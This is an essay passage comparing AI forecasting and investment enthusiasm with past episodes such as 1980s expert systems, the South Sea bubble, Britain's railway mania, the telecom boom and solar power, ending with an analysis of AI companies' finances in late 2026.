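The next boom centered on useful products. In the early 1980s, companies began to profit from some expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Nearly every large American company set up an AI group. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own projects. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

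Engineers and funders expected the success to spread much further than it did. Configuring a computer depends on rules that a specialist can write down, but supporters also imagined a system that would pool the knowledge of many doctors and outperform any one of them. Many of the companies later failed, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without producing the planned intelligent computers.

Experienced researchers had warned about this while the field was still well funded. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, where Drew McDermott described the unease of colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. Patrick Winston of MIT recalled that when funding was scarce, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". In this boom, the most experienced researchers seem to have been among the more cautious.

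### Ninety-five predictions

The idea that AI is always twenty years away owes much to Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They classed 62 of the 95 as expert predictions, and 21 of those (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

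That comparison relied on the misread spreadsheet column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority". The comparison counted Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but the 2014 paper on famous predictions had already repeated their finding.

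The error doesn't affect results for the whole collection. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, so people did favour that range. But in Armstrong's regrouped figures, AGI researchers predicted similar waits twice as often as other AI researchers, so this preference may exist mainly in a small part of the field.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke seems unfair.

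Their last comparison is weaker than it looks. The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same waiting times as the rest, which they took as a sign that newer predictions had the same faults. But a forecast from 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its wait was less than 42 years, so the failed group could not have included the forecasts with the longest waits.

The collection isn't very varied either. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in one version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

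### Applying the record to current forecasts

Every date forecast for human-level AI that passed before language models appeared was too early. This record is weaker evidence of optimism than it seems, because until AGI arrives, a forecast can be proved too early but not too late. If AGI arrives in 2035, Simon's 1960 forecast of human-level AI by 1980 will have been 55 years too early, and anyone who said 2100 at the time will have been 65 years too late. The second error is larger, but it can't be counted until AGI arrives.

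The early forecasts show that brilliant people who build a technology can misjudge its future by decades, and that they have read too much into success in mathematics before. Dwarkesh Patel's recent change of mind resembles Simon's reasoning in that both took progress in proving theorems as a sign of what machines would soon do in other fields. However, Simon had only a handful of programs that each did one thing, while forecasters now have years of measurements and far more general models.

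Past forecasting errors don't show how much to adjust current forecasts. Chess took four times as long as Simon expected, but in summer 2022 the researchers forecast four to ten years for five language and programming tasks that ChatGPT could do about three months later. Multiplying their forecasts by four would have given 16 to 40 years, making them less accurate.

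## How AI enthusiasm compares with past technology bubbles

Critics of AI enthusiasm often compare it with financial bubbles, periods when investors paid far more for assets than later earnings justified. The comparison merges three questions whose answers can differ: whether the technology worked, whether it arrived when its supporters promised, and whether investors got their money back. Britain's railways worked well, but most people who bought railway shares at the height of the 1840s boom lost money. Someone who correctly predicts a crash in AI shares could likewise be wrong about AGI.

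### Newton and the South Sea Company

Isaac Newton lost about a third of his fortune in the South Sea bubble of 1720, when he was nearly 80. He had run the Royal Mint for two decades, a job that required him to follow commodity prices and currencies, and until then he had been a careful and successful investor. In *Isaac Newton and the perils of the financial South Sea*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2020) pieced together Newton's trades from sale orders and other incomplete records.

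The South Sea Company had a monopoly on British trade with much of South America, but most of its income was interest on government debt. In 1720 it arranged to take over most of the national debt in exchange for its own shares. Newton already owned shares and had bought most of them for £100 or less each. In April he ordered the sale of 100 shares, probably all or nearly all he had, and made about £20,000. The price then climbed steeply. In June, close to the peak, he put nearly all his money back in, and he kept buying as the price began to fall.

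By mid-1721 Newton had about £20,000 left of the roughly £30,000 he had owned before the boom. He would have had more than £50,000 if he had stayed out after April. The bubble did not ruin him, contrary to popular accounts. People who had bought by mid-1719 and held for a few years gained about 50% plus dividends.

Newton could certainly have followed the arithmetic. A newspaper article in April 1720 argued that the higher the price at which the company sold new shares, the better for investors. Odlyzko illustrates this with a company that has 500 shares and $100,000 in assets, or $200 a share. It then sells 2,000 new shares:

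At $400 each: ($100,000 + $800,000) ÷ 2,500 = $360 a share

At $600 each: ($100,000 + $1,200,000) ÷ 2,500 = $520 a share

The original owners gain only because the new ones paid $400 for something worth $360, or $600 for something worth $520. Critics published refutations within two weeks. Newton sold during those same days, so he may have read them or seen the flaw himself.

Nobody knows why Newton changed his mind about the South Sea scheme, because he left no explanation. Odlyzko blames groupthink, which is plausible, since an estimated 80–90% of British investors bought in, including the Bank of England, which had tried to stop the scheme. Newton's loss was so large partly because he put nearly everything he had into South Sea shares. A dead friend's estate that he helped manage also bought the shares but kept much of its money in Bank of England stock.

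### Railway forecasts

British investors in the 1840s had some reason to trust railway promoters. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a railway boom in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. The people who had warned against it looked foolish ten years later.

The forecasts from that boom also seemed to have been good. Specialists called traffic takers counted the stagecoach passengers along a planned route and assumed that a railway would carry twice as many. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, adds up the figures for six prominent lines:

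| | Forecast in 1836 | Result in 1843 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5.7 million | £11.6 million |
| Yearly revenue | £1.05 million | £0.84 million |
| Yearly profit | £0.59 million | £0.52 million |
| Profit as a share of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Engineers had underestimated the cost by half, but revenue was only 20% below the forecast, and by 1845 it had nearly caught up. This was partly luck, because the traffic takers had left out long-term growth, and that omission happened to offset their other mistakes. Almost everyone, including the critics of railways, believed that traffic had exceeded all expectations. The number of passengers had, but revenue hadn't, because most passengers travelled short distances and many paid low fares.

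Between 1844 and 1846 Parliament authorised about 8,000 miles of new railway in a country that had about 2,000. The traffic takers' forecasts implied that the industry's revenue would rise from £6 million in 1845 to at least £24 million by 1850 or 1851. Odlyzko shows that investors could have checked this against a widely known estimate of coach travel. In 1834, stagecoach passengers travelled about 358 million miles in total. If railways replaced all the coaches, doubled the travel and charged the usual two old pence a mile (with 240 pence to the pound), passengers would pay

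358 million × 2 × 2 ÷ 240 ≈ £6 million a year

Adding an equal amount for freight gives £12 million, half of what the forecasts implied. The railways actually earned about £13.8 million in 1850. Each forecast looked reasonable on its own, but forecasts for rival lines counted the same passengers.

According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), promoters said that a mile of new line would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year, or 10% of its cost. A mile typically cost £30,000–40,000 and brought in £1,000–1,500 a year. At the midpoints of those ranges, annual revenue was 3.6% of the cost, and running the trains used up about two-fifths of that revenue. An index of railway shares fell 64% between summer 1845 and the end of 1849.

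Investors in Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s included Charles Darwin, the philosopher John Stuart Mill and Charles Babbage, who had designed mechanical computers. Charles Mackay, who had published the best-known book on financial manias, *Extraordinary Popular Delusions*, in 1841, was also enthusiastic. In October 1845 he told the readers of his Glasgow newspaper that with railways "the foundation is broad and secure" (Odlyzko, 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*). He was among a minority who expected Britain to build well over 100,000 miles of railway. The network peaked at about 20,000 miles around 1920.

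Some economists doubt that this was a bubble, because dividends, growth and risk seem to explain the share prices throughout. If they are right, investors priced the shares sensibly given what they expected, but the revenue forecasts were still far too high.

### Internet traffic

In the late 1990s, telecom companies spent on the order of $100 billion on long-distance optical fibre in the United States. Engineers and executives justified the spending by saying that internet traffic doubled about every 100 days. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), who were also industry insiders at AT&T, found in *Growth of the Internet* that traffic roughly doubled each year.

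If traffic doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365 ÷ d) in a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| 100 days | 12.6 times | About 2,000 times |
| One year | 2 times | 8 times |

A company that believed the 100-day figure and built enough fibre for three years of growth would have had about 250 times as much as it needed.

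The claim had briefly been true. Internet traffic grew about a hundredfold in 1995 and 1996, then went back to roughly doubling each year, but people kept quoting the old rate. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks connect to one another, said that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so". According to the exchange's own statistics, doubling took more than 200 days.

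As with the railways, a simple calculation would have exposed the mistake. Traffic that doubles every three months for six years grows by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. To carry that much, the United States would have needed over 600,000 high-capacity links from coast to coast, far more than all its existing fibre could provide. Telecom engineers could easily have worked this out, but they seem to have trusted the claimed growth rate because colleagues kept repeating it and because they had seen such growth themselves.

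The trend they quoted had already ended, so their mistake was different from extending a measured trend too far. People who extend METR's time horizons can at least check whether the latest models still fit the trend.

Coffman and Odlyzko say the telecom crash came when investors realised capacity far exceeded traffic. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002. It took until January 2018 to recover, allowing for inflation. Internet traffic kept growing throughout the crash.

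### What makes a technology prone to bubbles

Finding out what causes bubbles requires comparing technologies that had them with technologies that didn't. For *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not investors had speculated on them. They then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones, including the internet, keyhole surgery and liquid crystal displays.

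They found four conditions that make a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty about who will make money from the technology and how. The second is the presence of companies whose fortunes depend on that technology alone, which lets investors bet on it directly. The third is a persuasive story that leads many people to the same belief at once. The fourth is inexperienced investors who don't realise how much is unknown.

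The online toy shop eToys met all four conditions: nobody had yet built a profitable internet retailer, eToys had no other business, its chief executive said it had to grow fast and worry about profits later, and many new investors were buying internet shares. In February 2000 eToys was worth $7.7 billion, more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. Its revenue in 1999 was $30 million, which Toys "R" Us could take in a day. eToys closed in March 2001.

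The same technology can produce a bubble in one place and not in another. In 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with electric arc lamps, and wealthy local people financed his company through personal connections. There was hardly any market in the shares. In London, anyone could buy shares in companies using Brush's system and had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital in the first five months of 1882, and the shares crashed in May. The lamps were equally good in both cities, so the London crash can't have been caused by their quality.

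The account is partly circular, however. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if it came with many new investors and a recognisable story, so two of their four conditions for a bubble are partly built into its definition. They also had to judge from old newspapers how persuasive a story had been. They claim only that the conditions make a bubble more likely.

In 2025 Goldfarb told *Wired* that AI met all four conditions, and he gave it a score of eight out of eight. AGI makes an exceptionally good story, because a company that automated nearly all cognitive work could in theory earn a large share of the world's income. It is also unclear whether the profits will go to the companies that make the models, their suppliers or their customers.

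The condition about inexperienced investors is harder to assess. Until recently they could not easily buy shares in the leading model makers, but Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), small investors traded about $772 million of its shares that day, the most for any new listing since records began in 2012. That is less than 1% of the $93.5 billion Anthropic raised, so professional investors probably still affect the price far more.

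### Solar power and the opposite error

Comparing AI only with bubbles such as the South Sea Company and the telecom boom assumes from the start that the enthusiasts are wrong. With solar power, the cautious official forecasts were wrong. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to about 244 by 2030, but it passed that level in 2016. The environmental group Greenpeace projected 921 gigawatts by 2030, which must have seemed unrealistic, but capacity passed 1,400 gigawatts in 2023.

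For years, the agency's reports repeated the error, showing that yearly installations would soon level off when they in fact kept rising. The agency says its scenarios describe what would happen under particular policies and are not predictions. New subsidies explain part of the difference, but the agency also expected panel prices to fall much more slowly than they did.

Many investors in solar companies lost money anyway. Cheaper panels helped solar power spread but squeezed the manufacturers' profits. Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012, and China's Suntech, once the largest maker of panels, defaulted on its bonds a year later. An investor who was right about solar power when the official experts were wrong could still have lost everything by choosing the wrong company.

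Solar power doesn't show that enthusiasts are usually right either. Forecasters who expected cheap green hydrogen by 2024 were too optimistic.

| Case | Did the technology work? | Did it arrive when promised? | Did investors get their money back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sea Company, 1720 | There was no new technology | The promised trading profits never came | Early holders did; people who bought near the peak lost heavily |
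| British railways, 1830s | Yes | Construction cost twice the forecast, but revenue nearly matched it by 1845 | Yes |
| British railways, 1840s | Yes | No; companies had built about half of the authorised miles by the early 1850s | Mostly not |
| Internet and telecom, late 1990s | Yes | No; traffic doubled each year, not every 100 days | Mostly not, if they bought near the peak |
| Solar power since 2009 | Yes | Much earlier than official forecasts | Mixed; several leading manufacturers failed |
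| AI since 2022 | Yes, for a growing range of tasks | Test results often came early, company leaders' broad claims late | Not yet known |

Every technology in the table worked, so these cases can't show how often an exciting technology disappoints. The expert systems of the 1980s would be a less flattering comparison for AI, because they worked but spread much less than their supporters expected.

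### AI companies' finances in late 2026

AI companies have far more revenue than eToys ever did, and far larger losses. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) gives Anthropic's results from its share prospectus. OpenAI isn't listed and doesn't publish its accounts, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* repeats figures that the Wall Street Journal obtained from people familiar with the matter. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported the results of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training and running AI models. The spending estimate is JPMorgan's, as reported in International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025*.

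| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion (a year earlier: $1.4 billion) |
| Anthropic's net loss, third quarter of 2026 | $23.3 billion |
| Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power | About $895 billion |
| Anthropic's market value, December 4 | About $1,660 billion |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of November | $50 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation in its current funding talks | $1,250 billion |
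| Nvidia's quarterly revenue, reported November 17 | $115.8 billion |
| Nvidia's quarterly net income | $65.3 billion |
| Worldwide spending on AI in 2026 | About $900 billion |

Anthropic's share price has swung sharply since its IPO. The company sold its shares at $83, and they reached $115.10 on the first day of trading. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that they fell as low as $73.85 on November 25. On December 4 they closed at a record $126, up 71% from the low nine days earlier. On the same day, Nvidia and other chipmakers fell by about 8% after news that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20% below its internal target.

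The Nasdaq lost 18% between October 6 and November 20, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq's gains for the year*. A JPMorgan strategist told CNN that the sell-off looked like "a mild cold". Falls of this size are weak evidence that a crash is coming. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* points out that the Nasdaq fell by more than 10% at least 12 times in the five years before March 2000 and recovered each time.

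Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

### The case for a bubble

AI companies and their suppliers are spending much more than AI currently earns. Suppose the $900 billion of spending that JPMorgan expects this year buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The equipment has to earn about $237 billion a year after running costs, or about $146 billion if it lasts ten years. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $118 billion a year at recent rates, before costs. Companies will probably spend at least another $900 billion next year.

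This comparison is unfair in one respect, because other companies also earn money from AI, for example by using it to choose advertisements. But the equipment's lifetime is a serious concern, because companies may have to replace an AI chip within a few years, whereas a railway built in 1847 could still earn money decades later, when traffic had grown.

Revenue growth has also slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, and OpenAI's has reportedly stalled since September. Both companies have cut some prices, and Chinese competitors are improving. If the price of a given ability falls to a thirteenth in a year, revenue stays level only if customers use 13 times as much of it or pay for something better. The railways similarly carried more passengers than promised but earned less money.

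Nvidia's profits are weak evidence that spending on AI will pay off, because Nvidia's sales are the AI companies' costs. The same was true of Cisco, which sold network equipment during the internet boom and did very well until its customers stopped buying.

Funds that copy a share index have to buy whatever is in it, regardless of price. By one estimate, they could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. People who didn't choose AI shares are also at risk. The finance professor Itay Goldstein told Penn Today that the bubble is concentrated in the seven largest technology companies, which make up so much of the American market that ordinary pension savers own them too.

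### The case against

The best argument that AI is not a bubble is how fast customers' spending has grown. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, and forecasters who were mostly enthusiastic about AI set their 2025 revenue forecast far too low. Railway and telecom investors paid to build for traffic that never came, while AI companies have struggled to meet demand. Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter because it had to buy scarce computing hardware at inflated prices.

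Share prices are high but not as extreme as in 2000. The Korea Times put Anthropic's value at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. eToys was worth about 257 times its yearly sales.

It is possible to work out roughly what Anthropic's price requires. Suppose investors want 10% a year for five years, and that the company will then be worth 25 times its yearly profit and keep a quarter of its revenue as profit:

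Value needed in 2031: $1,660 billion × 1.1⁵ ≈ $2,670 billion

Profit needed: $2,670 billion ÷ 25 ≈ $107 billion a year

Revenue needed: $107 billion ÷ 0.25 ≈ $430 billion a year

That is a little over six times the current rate, or growth of about 45% a year. Anthropic grew by slightly more than that in its latest quarter alone, so the target isn't absurd, and it doesn't require AGI. The profit margin would be harder to reach, since the company's losses now exceed its revenue. If it kept a tenth of its revenue as profit, it would need over $1 trillion in revenue a year.

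AI spending is also a smaller share of the economy than railway investment was during the railway boom. Railway investment in 1847 was around 8% of Britain's GDP. Worldwide spending on AI this year equals about 3% of American GDP, and some of that spending is outside the United States. A crash might therefore do less damage, though borrowing has grown and would add to the damage.

These arguments apply to different companies, so they don't necessarily cancel out. Revenue may well grow enough to repay investors in AI as a whole while one of the two leading model makers fails to meet its commitments.

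### What a fall in share prices would mean

Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on November 20, 2026, the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Traders were worried about whether newly elected governors would slow data centre construction, who would run Nvidia after its chief executive resigned, and whether AI companies would earn enough to cover their spending, none of which was news about what AI models can do.

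A share price depends on future profits and on the return that investors demand. For a company whose profits grow steadily,

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose investors expect an AI company to make $100 billion next year, with profits growing by 3% a year, and they want an 8% return:

$100 billion ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $2,000 billion

The company's value can fall without any change in what its models can do. If competitors force it to cut prices and its profit halves, its value falls to $1,000 billion. If profits stay the same but investors become nervous and want a 10% return, its value falls to about $1,430 billion.

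Faster progress could even cause a crash. If several companies made equally good models and kept undercutting one another's prices, AI could become extremely capable and cheap while nobody made much profit from it, as happened to many solar manufacturers. Investors would then have overestimated profits even though people who expected rapid progress were right.

A crash could still delay AGI by making it harder for companies to raise money for data centres. In that case, forecasters who assumed that spending would keep rising would have given dates that were too early, even if they had judged the technology correctly.

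The reasons for a fall matter more than its size. If customers cancelled subscriptions because agents could not do the work they were bought for, that would be evidence that people had overestimated AI's usefulness. OpenAI's missed target is closer to such evidence than most recent bad news, because the Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed GPT-6.2's slow start. But OpenAI also says that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, and its customers may have moved to Anthropic. The number of businesses that give up AI altogether would be better evidence than either company's share price.
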